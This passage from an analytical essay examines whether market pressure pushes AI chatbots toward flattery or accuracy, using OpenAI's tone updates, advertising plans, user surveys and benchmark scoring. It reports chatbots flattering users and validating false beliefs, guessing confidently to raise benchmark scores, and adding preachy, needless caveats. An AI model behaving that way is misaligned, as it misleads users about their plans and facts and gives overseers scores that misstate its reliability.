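The Decoder's example of the effect is that ChatGPT now often ends a reply by suggesting several next steps. These suggestions can prolong a conversation without flattering the user. Offering to write a shopping list after giving a soup recipe is harmless, but offering to draft the café owner's letter to the bank treats her weak plan as settled. An engagement metric would count either offer as a success if the user accepted it.

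OpenAI also made changes that could reduce use. On 3 October it updated the default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced undesirable responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, at the end of the month the company updated its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, with a section discouraging language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. ChatGPT also began to suggest breaks during long sessions.

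OpenAI could make these changes without giving up much growth. In a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. If all 1.2 million had stopped using ChatGPT, the percentage loss would have been about one thirtieth of the 5% increase the company wanted, though heavy users would make up a larger share of daily visitors. Making the default model more candid for everyone could affect far more people, so a company might sincerely protect its most vulnerable users while still flattering the rest.

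### Personality settings and the Code Red

OpenAI responded to complaints about coldness by letting customers choose a personality. In mid-October Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. Customers could soon select options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and by January 2026 they could also adjust warmth and enthusiasm separately.

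These settings let OpenAI sell warmth without openly selling agreement. A friendly assistant can still tell the café owner that her street is too quiet. But warmth and agreement may be harder to separate in practice, since further training for warmth has also made models less accurate. A menu setting might affect answers less than training does, and OpenAI could check this by running its sycophancy test on each personality.

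Letting users choose a personality also does not make the default less important. People who select "candid" already know they want criticism. Someone who is proud of a weak plan has less reason to look for that setting and may not suspect that the default responses are too kind.

On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red". In a memo to staff, he called for improvements to ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by the Associated Press in Newsday. OpenAI would delay its work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. Google had released Gemini 3 a few weeks earlier. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirms the memo from its own sources, but reports that Altman didn't specify exactly which fixes should come first.

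In this case, competition led OpenAI to put improving its product ahead of a new source of revenue. The planned reliability improvements would presumably reduce ChatGPT's mistakes, but personalisation could help or harm accuracy. ChatGPT might remember that the café owner has only six months of savings, which would make its warning more useful, or it might learn that she comes back more often when praised, and so flatter her.

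OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, played down the code red as a common way for businesses to regain focus. In an interview reported by Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, he also stressed sales to businesses, a market where Anthropic had become a favourite of software engineers. OpenAI was therefore trying to win back two groups of customers with quite different tastes, and personality settings were one way to serve both.

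On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time its GPT-5.2 reasoning model spent thinking at two of its settings because users preferred faster responses, according to its release notes. On 3 February it made another small cut to one of them. The company said it was looking for the best balance between speed and answer quality. Users notice a delay immediately, but they may never notice an error that a few more seconds of thinking would have prevented. Evans and colleagues worried about this kind of undetected error, which is unrelated to flattery.

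### Retiring GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It said it was doing so because newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that many of those remaining users were furious, partly because they found its successor cold.

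The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o. OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), so most users couldn't have chosen it. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Subscribers also had to pick it from a menu instead of accepting the default, which many people never change. If OpenAI was counting from the 800 million weekly users it had reported in the autumn, 0.1% would be 800,000 people.

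Even 2% would be a small minority, however. Six months after the protest, the great majority of subscribers had moved to models that OpenAI considered less sycophantic, and the company judged it acceptable to disappoint the rest. Because customers actually made this choice, it is better evidence than a survey. But GPT-5.2 was also much more capable than GPT-4o, so a subscriber might have missed the old model's manner and still preferred the new one for work. The figures can't show which model people would have chosen if both had been equally capable.

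OpenAI continued to serve the demand that GPT-4o had revealed. It said that feedback from the model's supporters had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also kept GPT-4o available through the API at the time, so other companies could keep building products with it.

### A year of adjustments to tone

OpenAI's release notes for 2026 describe a series of changes to how ChatGPT's faster models talk:

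| Date | What OpenAI said it changed |
|---|---|
| 22 January | Made the default personality more conversational and better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February | Made replies more measured and grounded |
| 3 March | Reduced needless dead ends, caveats and overly declarative phrasing |
| 16 March | Reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | Made everyday conversation more natural and cut overlong replies |

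The first two changes came less than three weeks apart and seem to conflict, which suggests that OpenAI was still searching for a manner that most people liked. None of the five entries mentions flattery or agreement. The closest thing to a rule about sycophancy came on 18 August, when the company clarified in its Model Spec how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises.

The March changes followed complaints from users, some of whom had cancelled their subscriptions because ChatGPT had become preachy, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*. They had asked for information and received lines such as "First of all — you're not broken", along with advice to take a breath. The magazine doesn't say how many people left, but this is one of the few reports of customers cancelling a paid subscription over a chatbot's manner.

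These customers were annoyed by phrases meant to comfort them, not by being contradicted. They found it condescending to be comforted when they weren't upset. The same assistant may therefore suit both people who miss a warm one and people who resent an intrusive one, if it is friendly when they want company and brief when they want a fact. It doesn't have to praise either group's ideas to do this.

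OpenAI says in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the update of 3 March directly reflected user feedback and also made answers more accurate. Cutting pointless caveats can improve an answer, but a caveat is sometimes the most important part, as when a chatbot tells the café owner that her plan works only if 300 people a day walk past. Users who find such caveats tiresome will ask for fewer of them, and a company that listens to its users has to decide which ones to keep.

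The update of 16 March fits The Information's report of a push for engagement, since "I can tell you these three things that…" is a way to get the user to send another message. OpenAI said only that it was improving the tone of follow-ups and reducing teasers, without explaining what had caused them. TechRound, a British business site, wrongly took the note as an admission that OpenAI had trained its models to value engagement over honesty. OpenAI's decision to reduce the teasers shows that a device for prolonging conversations can irritate people enough to become a commercial problem.

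By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI seemed to be focused on other things. It made GPT-6 the default in October, and that month's entries in its *ChatGPT release notes* mostly concern features such as a tool for trying on clothes, access for free users to a service that analyses their finances, and always-on agents called dots. A dot can text its owner when it has news. If that becomes a common reason to open the app, OpenAI will have a way to bring people back that doesn't rely on praising them, though frequent messages could create a different kind of dependence.

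### Advertising and the length of a conversation

On 16 January 2026, less than seven weeks after the code red delayed its advertising plans, OpenAI announced that it would start testing ads in the United States. They would appear for logged-in adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not on more expensive plans.

Altman had been sceptical of the idea. In 2024 he said he liked a business model in which customers knew they weren't the product, and in June 2025 he warned that letting payment affect the chatbot's output would be "a trust-destroying moment", as The Decoder recounts. OpenAI gave up the first position but promised to respect the second. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company set these rules:

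- Advertisements don't influence answers, and they appear separately with a clear label.
- Advertisers don't see conversations, and OpenAI doesn't sell them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation, and there will always be some way to avoid advertisements.
- OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust ahead of revenue.
- During the test, no advertisements appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics, or in accounts that OpenAI believes belong to minors.

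The stated reason for the advertisements is access, since they pay for a better free service with fewer limits. OpenAI later let free users opt out of them in exchange for fewer daily messages. This exchange illustrates the new incentive, because a free user who sends another message may also see another advertisement, unlike a subscriber on a flat fee.

Advertising could distort answers in two ways. An advertiser might want ChatGPT to recommend its product, which would serve somebody other than the user and so isn't sycophancy. The rule on independent answers is aimed at this danger. Less directly, an advertisement for espresso machines might appear under the café owner's business plan. The seller loses a customer if ChatGPT talks the owner out of the plan, so it benefits from the same encouraging answer she hopes to hear, even though she may lose her savings by following it.

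OpenAI's rule also forbids this, as long as the people who train the model never reward it for anything that advertising revenue depends on. Customers can't check that from outside the company. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, a critique of the plan from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, therefore asks regulators to consider regular independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who improve advertising and those who shape the model's behaviour. The separation would help only if it covered return visits as well as clicks on advertisements, because a user who comes back for praise can then be shown advertisements for unrelated products.

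OpenAI excludes advertisements from conversations about sensitive subjects, so conversations about mental health earn no advertising revenue directly. This weakens the incentive to flatter users where flattery may do the most harm. But the published list of exclusions doesn't mention quarrels with a spouse or plans to leave a job, and OpenAI announced the exclusions only for the test.

### Claude without advertisements, and apps that sell a relationship

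Anthropic publicly took the opposite position in February 2026, when it committed to keeping Claude free of advertising. It argued that advertisements would give it a reason to maximise use of the product, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. The argument is sound, and it is also good marketing for a company that earns most of its money from usage fees paid by businesses. Anthropic gave up much less than OpenAI would have by making the same promise, because it had fewer free users to support.

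Keeping out advertisers doesn't by itself prevent sycophancy. Claude carried no advertisements in December 2025, when Sharma, McCain and colleagues found it validating some users' false beliefs. That behavior must have another cause, such as training on human preferences or on polite human conversation. Consumer subscriptions could also contribute, since Anthropic wants customers to renew them.

Replika, one of the first companion apps, sells chatbots that act as friends or partners, and for a time it ran on OpenAI's technology. The company's former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and anxiety. A customer who feels this way can't easily switch to a cheaper rival, because the new app wouldn't have the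 same companion, so the attachment gives the seller some power to raise prices.

The usual check on a seller is also weaker for companion chatbots, because someone who pays for company gets what she bought when the chatbot makes her feel less alone. The warmth she is paying for doesn't have to include agreement, since a friend who argues can be better company than one who never does. The Chai trial doesn't show how much agreement adds to a companion's appeal, because its developers measured only usage.

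OpenAI has moved closer to this market. In 2020 its employees were already debating emotional dependence on Replika. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, says that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was foreseen". By autumn 2025 the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, and in January 2026 it was still developing a version of ChatGPT for them. OpenAI justifies this as treating adults like adults, a reasonable principle that also serves customers who had complained that ChatGPT was no longer a friend.

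### Lawsuits and official letters

Harmful validation can cost a company money even if users enjoy it. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. After one family sued in August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis. It later introduced parental alerts and software that estimates whether a user is under 18. In December 2025 a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, calling on them to address sycophantic and delusional answers.

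Such pressure discourages companies from maximizing engagement, because the longest conversations carry the greatest legal risk. It also applies to a narrow set of cases. A court can consider a lawsuit when a family has records of what a chatbot said and can point to a grave harm. The café owner would have a much harder case, since she would need to show that an honest opinion would have stopped her and that the café didn't fail for some other reason. Most people who receive bad advice lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

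OpenAI's changes follow this pattern. The company worked quickly on delusions, self-harm and emotional dependence after the lawsuits and the newspaper investigations, and the evidence suggests it made progress. A team of Stanford psychiatrists and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found clear improvement, except when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Neither group tested whether GPT-5 gave more candid opinions of business plans.

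### What the companies now measure

The most useful record of commercial pressure would be one sycophancy test that independent researchers repeated on every new default model. OpenAI's published results don't provide this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers the models that ran ChatGPT until GPT-6 replaced them in October. Its safety chapter includes a test for emotional reliance but no separate score for sycophancy, so readers can't use it to tell whether the improvement from 0.145 to 0.052 has lasted.

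In the emotional reliance test, simulated users try to draw the model into unhealthy dependence over a long exchange, and graders check every reply. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor. However, a model could pass by encouraging a lonely user to call her sister while still praising every idea she has.

Anthropic also tests its own models on prompts about user wellbeing. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 performed similarly to earlier Anthropic models and, in a separate assessment, that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Opus 4.8. These results don't show how often either model flatters users, and they can't be compared with OpenAI's sycophancy scores. Buyers can't identify the least sycophantic assistant from these documents, which weakens any incentive to compete on candour.

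OpenAI gives much more detail about factual errors. By its own measure, GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer of them than the previous default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, on three sets of difficult questions. One set covers medicine, law and finance, where customers often can't check an answer themselves. The company has evidently worked on accuracy even there, where the economic models predict a weak incentive. Fear of liability or the hope of winning professional customers could explain that.

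Another of the three sets consists of conversations in which users had reported a factual error. This is a better use of user feedback than the thumbs-up data in April 2025, because the company checks the facts instead of rewarding whatever people liked. But the set can include only mistakes that somebody noticed, and a user who was happy to be told, wrongly, that her plan was sound would have had no reason to report it.

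## Evidence that customers pay for accuracy

When people describe the AI they want, they ask for truth more often than anything else. It is harder to find out whether they will pay for it, because companies sell accuracy bundled with a model's other qualities, such as coding ability and speed.

### What people ask for

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Participants imagined giving an AI model a set of core principles and described, in two to five sentences, the traits it should always show and any behaviour they didn't want to see. They had no list to choose from, and a researcher later sorted the answers by the values mentioned.

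Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, followed by helpfulness or friendliness, counted as one category, at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each. Nobody asked for less truthfulness. Truthfulness would still lead if helpfulness, friendliness and politeness were combined. Helpfulness or friendliness was requested by 348 people and politeness by 331, which makes at most 679 people, fewer than the 729 who wanted truthfulness.

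However, the survey can't show whether people value truth over agreement, because the researchers' list of values had no category for an assistant that takes the user's side. A few answers suggest some demand for one. One person wanted the AI to "validate why I may feel certain ways", and another wanted responses that fitted their religious views. The answers were also short, averaging 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as the first things that came to mind. Sorting the answers took judgement, and a second person who independently sorted a tenth of them agreed only moderately with the first.

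People also meant different things by truth. Most asked only for facts or accuracy. Of those who explained further, some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of a question so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. A company could satisfy all of them on the boiling point of water, but on immigration, a customer who wants the expert consensus and a customer who distrusts experts may reward different answers as true. This resembles the market Mullainathan and Shleifer describe, in which each newspaper slants towards its own readers, except that these customers would sincerely believe they were buying the truth.

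### How users catch a flatterer

Some customers act on their wish for candour. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examined how people recognise sycophancy and what they do about it, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT.

Users found sensible ways to test whether ChatGPT was just agreeing with them. One, who relied on it for a start-up, deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others asked about their own work while pretending to be someone else, or reworded a question to see whether the answer changed. Several put the same request to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had given praise.

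These tests work best for people who already know the answer or suspect flattery, so they offer less protection to someone who is proud of a bad plan. Users can also misjudge what they see. One remembered ChatGPT's April release as objective and thought the flattery began after May, although OpenAI withdrew an April update for being too flattering.

Many users who noticed the chatbot flattering them tried to correct it by giving it a critical character to play or phrasing their requests as blunt commands. This kind of dissatisfaction loses the company little revenue, because a customer who fixes the product with a sentence of instructions keeps paying for it. Comparing ChatGPT with Claude is a bigger commercial threat because it introduces the customer to a rival product, but the study doesn't report how many people moved their subscriptions.

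The researchers searched a forum for posts containing words related to flattery, then estimated by counting words that about 9.5% of the discussions they found expressed serious concern about sycophancy. Because of how the posts were selected, the figure doesn't show how common that concern is among ChatGPT's users or across the forum. Some people in the same discussions were coping with trauma or isolation and actively wanted affirmation. A less agreeable chatbot might be a worse product for them.

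### Why a wish may not become a purchase

People can say in a survey that they want truth without having to pay more, wait longer or hear that their own idea is bad. Naveed and Fain cite the truthfulness survey at the start of their own study, in which people rated an accuracy-first assistant lower than the default.

Both results could hold even if people are sincere, because the survey was about general principles and a conversation is about a particular case. The café owner may want AI systems to tell the truth in general and still feel that this one has misunderstood her café. She may also believe she is choosing truth when she picks the chatbot that agrees with her, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's model would predict, and as the participants who called validating chatbots unbiased apparently did.

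A customer may want truth more than politeness or speed, but if two products seem equally truthful to her, she will choose between them based on politeness and speed.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that if well-funded models still invent facts despite such clear demand for accuracy, current training methods must be failing to identify what people want. Two other explanations are possible. Companies may know what people want but find it technically difficult to supply, or something other than customers' wishes, such as the tests developers use to judge their models, may determine which models get built.

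### What business revenue can show

Businesses should be the customers most willing to pay for accuracy. They can test a product before buying it, they often employ people who know the right answers, and mistakes can cost them money. They also spend a lot on AI. Anthropic's usage fees came to about $3.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year at its current rate, and its president has said that most of its sales come from businesses.

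These sums show that businesses will pay for AI, but not which qualities they are paying for. A bank that buys Claude may want its coding ability, price, speed, security arrangements or existing compatibility with the bank's software. Accuracy overlaps with some of these. Code that fails to run is a kind of wrong answer, so a company that pays for a better coding model is partly paying for accuracy. But mistakes in code are easy to notice, so the purchase is little evidence of what the company would pay for an accurate summary of a contract that nobody will reread.

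Usage fees complicate the evidence because customers pay for wrong answers as well as right ones. If a programmer needs six attempts to get working code, the supplier bills for all six, so an inaccurate model could bring in more revenue per task in the short run. The supplier loses money only when customers notice the pattern and can switch to something better.

Demand for new models doesn't show whether customers pay for accuracy either. Developers' traffic to OpenAI's models roughly doubled in the two days after GPT-5 launched, but traffic measures use rather than spending, and GPT-5 was better at coding than GPT-4o as well as more truthful. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment preferred a newer model, but it too differed from its predecessor in many ways.

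A researcher could isolate the value of accuracy with a choice experiment. Buyers would pick one product from each of several pairs, with error rates, prices and speeds varied independently. Suppose a buyer is indifferent between a model that gets 90% of contract questions right for $20 a month and one that gets 95% right for $30. She then values the extra five percentage points at $10 a month, or $2 a month per point. The researcher could repeat the experiment for code and personal advice to see whether buyers would pay less per point where answers are harder to check.

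Even this experiment would measure only what accuracy is worth to buyers who have been told the error rates, and customers seldom are. The estimate would be an upper limit on what a truthful company could charge when it has to persuade customers that its product is more accurate. A better version would use real money, and would tell some buyers the error rates while leaving others to discover them. The difference between the two groups' bids would measure how much demand for accuracy is lost because buyers can't see which product is more accurate.

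### Who pays for a mistake

A few errors have come with a known price. The person who paid it was often not the one who had built the AI.

In February 2023 Google advertised Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, with a demonstration in which the chatbot said the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken one years earlier. When the mistake became public, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 8% in a day, reducing its market value by roughly $100 billion.

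In this case the maker's shareholders bore the loss, though only on paper. Investors were reacting to more than a mistake about a telescope. Microsoft had presented its own AI search that week, and the error suggested that Google, whose business depends on people trusting its answers, was rushing to catch up. No customer had yet bought or cancelled anything. The fall in the share price shows that investors thought a visible error could matter commercially, but it is much weaker evidence of what an error would cost if nobody noticed it.

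*New sources of inaccuracy*, an article about AI hallucinations, lists Air Canada's chatbot among systems that have misled the public. A passenger, Jake Moffatt, asked it about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

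Air Canada, which had put the chatbot on its website, bore this cost, and the tribunal made no order against the software's supplier. Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, so it probably wasn't a large language model like today's, but the same legal principle applies. A business that is liable for its chatbot's statements has a reason to buy an accurate one, though C$812 is a small incentive, and most passengers would have given up before reaching a tribunal.

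In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay the final instalment of a government contract worth about A$440,000. Its report on the country's welfare system contained references to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that the team had used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Case | Who paid | What it cost |
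|---|---|---|
| Bard demonstration, 2023 | Shareholders of Alphabet, the model's maker | About $100 billion in market value, on paper |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 | Air Canada, which used the chatbot | About C$812 |
| Deloitte's report, 2025 | Deloitte, which used the model | The last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 |

OpenAI refunded nothing in the Deloitte case, and a court or client would understandably look first to the firm that signed the report. Such costs reach the model's maker only if its customers respond by buying a more accurate model or using less AI. Those customers can instead have their own staff check the references. This protects the client but reduces the pressure on the maker to improve accuracy, because a business that has already paid for checking gains less from a model that doesn't need it.

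The Deloitte errors came to light because an academic who knew the subject noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. Invented sources are among the easiest mistakes to check. If the tool had instead steered the firm towards the conclusion its client wanted, using real references, there might have been no refund.

### Why guessing wins on tests

Buyers who can't test models themselves rely on published test scores, which companies advertise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these tests reward models for making things up. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

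Kalai and colleagues' argument has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow patterns, such as spelling, and some don't, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous. If a fact without a pattern appears only once in the training text, the model has very little chance of learning it, but it still learns what a birthday looks like. They show that, under certain assumptions, the share of these facts the model invents will be at least the share that appeared exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This would happen even if all the training text were true, and whatever customers wanted.

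Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. The second part of the argument explains why this hasn't gone further. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing correctly. A guess earns 0.3 points on average and an honest admission earns none, so the model should always guess. A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess is worth

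0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8,

and the model does better to admit that it doesn't know.

A model that is right with probability p gains from answering only if p is greater than L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the model gains from answering whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests, nine of which marked answers only as right or wrong. The tenth gave some credit for admitting ignorance, but might still have given a higher mark to a fair answer containing an invented fact.

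The effect on real benchmark scores can be large. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's post about the research, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The newer model, GPT-5-mini, often declined to answer, while the older o4-mini almost never did. The last two rows of this table follow from the percentages above them.

| For every 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
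|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

Ranked by accuracy in an advertisement, o4-mini would come slightly ahead of the more cautious model, although it made almost three times as many false statements. Advertised accuracy therefore differs from truthfulness in Evans and colleagues' sense, which allows a system to stay silent. A company could raise its advertised accuracy while making its product less truthful, and a correct figure could mislead a buyer who wanted truth. But the more cautious model wasn't very truthful either, since it gave wrong answers to more than half of the 48 questions it chose to answer.

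The revised version of the research, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests how this affects a developer's decisions. The researchers took four leading models and added a simple safeguard. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and if not, it declined to answer. The published scores allow the number of errors to be worked out:

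| For every 100 questions | Right, without safeguard | Right, with it | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

With the safeguard, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. Most people would accept that trade-off if a wrong answer could harm them at all. Even for Gemini, which had the least favourable trade-off, the safeguard was worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrong answer is at least 0.53 times as harmful as a right answer is helpful. Yet all four models became less accurate by the usual measure, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that this discourages developers from adopting such methods. The safeguard also requires extra computation for every question, and a company that charges a flat monthly fee has to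 absorb the cost.

This explanation for untruthful AI differs from the ones based on users' ratings because it doesn't depend on anyone wanting to be flattered. Developers want a high score, and buyers want a capable model and treat the score as evidence of one. The incentive is still commercial if high scores help sell the product, but how much they help is unclear because neither version of the research measured sales.

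### Scoreboards that charge for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main tests, because developers can ignore extra tests for invented facts and keep competing on accuracy. Each question would include its marking scheme, for example that a mistake loses one point. A model could then guess only when guessing is harmless.

Stating the penalty helped a little even without the safeguard. When the researchers told GPT-5 that it would lose a point for each error, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 per question. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models were so overconfident that they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

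At least one widely used scoreboard now penalises errors. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions. Models gain a point for each right answer and lose one for each wrong answer, with no change for declining to answer. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. The rate is 100% for a model that always guesses and zero for one that declines every question it can't answer correctly.

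Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place on the new index despite a hallucination rate of 88%, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports. It led because it answered so many questions correctly, though it was no more likely than earlier Gemini models to decline a question when it lacked the answer. The one-point penalty for a wrong answer was too small to offset its correct answers.

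*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives figures that show how the penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. Gemini got 54% of the questions right. If 88% of the rest were wrong, it gave about 40.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 got 43% right with a hallucination rate of 58%, or about 33 wrong answers per 100. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, Gemini leads 13.5 to 10. If a wrong answer loses three points, Gemini trails −67.5 to −56. The order changes at a penalty of about 1.5 points.

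No single ranking can identify the best model for every customer. Gemini suits someone preparing for a pub quiz, while Claude better suits a lawyer checking citations, though the lawyer would be more sensible to use neither. A test with a fixed penalty for mistakes relies on a guess about how much those mistakes matter to its readers. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and hallucination rates separately, so buyers can decide how much mistakes matter to them.

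According to the same article, Artificial Analysis added the test to its general index of model intelligence. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues had asked for, because a company that wants to rank high on the main index now loses points for false statements.

By the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by another Gemini 4 model at 11%. Artificial Analysis had revised its test, so the comparison with the 88% of a year earlier is only approximate, but the revision alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Google evidently learned how to make a model decline questions it can't answer, and thought this worth doing.

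Such a large fall in a published hallucination rate looks like the competitive half of the virtuous cycle that Evans and colleagues described. The customers' half is harder to see, because Google may have been responding to buyers, the leaderboard, bad publicity or its own researchers. The most accurate model on the leaderboard is a different one, Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% of answers correct, so buyers still have to choose between more correct answers and fewer hallucinations.

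Some older tests have become less useful now that models can search the web. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, GPT-5 with web search gets about 95% of SimpleQA right. Since about 3% of the test's questions are faulty, little room for improvement remains. Searching reduces how often a model has to guess, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a test without penalties still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. The Decoder also reports that researchers found niche subjects especially risky. A model that has seen fragments about a topic tends to answer wrongly, but it is more likely to admit that it doesn't know about a topic it has never seen.

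### Saying "I don't know" to a customer

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected in *The Conversation* in September 2025, shortly after the preprint appeared, that customers might not penalise errors even if every test did. He argued that users accustomed to confident answers would soon abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. He thought businesses would accept the cost of greater caution in high-stakes work such as medicine, but that companies would still have an incentive to make consumer products that guess.

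Some evidence supports his view of users. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review of why models fail, notes that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. Models trained on these ratings learn to sound confident whether or not they are right.

A constructed example shows how this could happen even if customers hate being wrong. As before, a model has a 30% chance of guessing correctly, a right answer is worth 1 point to the customer, an error costs her 3, and "I don't know" is worth nothing. Now suppose she discovers an error only some of the time, with probability v, and is otherwise as pleased with a wrong answer as with a right one. The value she believes she got from a guess is, on average,

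1 − 0.7 × v × (1 + 3) = 1 − 2.8v.

The guessing model's score, counting only the errors the customer discovers, is −1.8 if she discovers all of them, the same as on the test, but +0.72 if she discovers one in ten. In the second case she would rate the guessing model higher and choose to renew it, although it was losing her 1.8 points every time. She would prefer the honest model only if she discovered more than about 36% of the guessing model's errors. Customers can therefore penalise errors much less than the harm would justify, and a model developed using a test with a realistic penalty would get lower ratings from them.

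The example may understate the value of saying "I don't know", since a customer might respect a source for admitting its limits and trust its other answers more. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people quite commonly wanted an AI to say when it is unsure, and 18% of answers fell into a category that included such requests. However, this is again evidence of what people say they want, while Xing's prediction is about what the same people would do after the fifth refusal in an afternoon.

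A truthful chatbot probably wouldn't have to refuse nearly as often as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA, where it declined 52% of the questions. That test covers obscure facts that few people need from day to day, such as the years in which a nineteenth-century general was vice president. For everyday questions, the model usually knows the answer or can look it up. Kalai and colleagues also want models to consider how much harm a wrong answer could do. A chatbot could then suggest what an unfamiliar acronym might stand for but refuse to estimate a dose of medicine, so customers would see refusals mainly where a wrong guess could hurt them.

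This answers the strongest form of Xing's objection, but it assumes that the model can identify what is at stake. Kalai and colleagues admit that users rarely say how sure they need an answer to be. When the café owner asks how many people walk down her street, she may be curious or about to sign a lease. To keep the chatbot from either refusing or inventing an answer, a company could have it ask her which it is, or give her a rough figure and tell her to stand outside and count before she signs.

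Caution is also worth paying for only if models hedge when they are likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked to, and found that 75% of their wrong answers carried no hedge. The hedges they did give were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, so a customer who ignored them all would lose many correct answers, and 40% of the answers she kept would still be wrong.

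The models did no better when questions left out something essential, such as what the question referred to. They sometimes responded with a request for clarification, but of the 471 answers they attempted, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. The rest treated the question as complete, and 52% of those answers were wrong.

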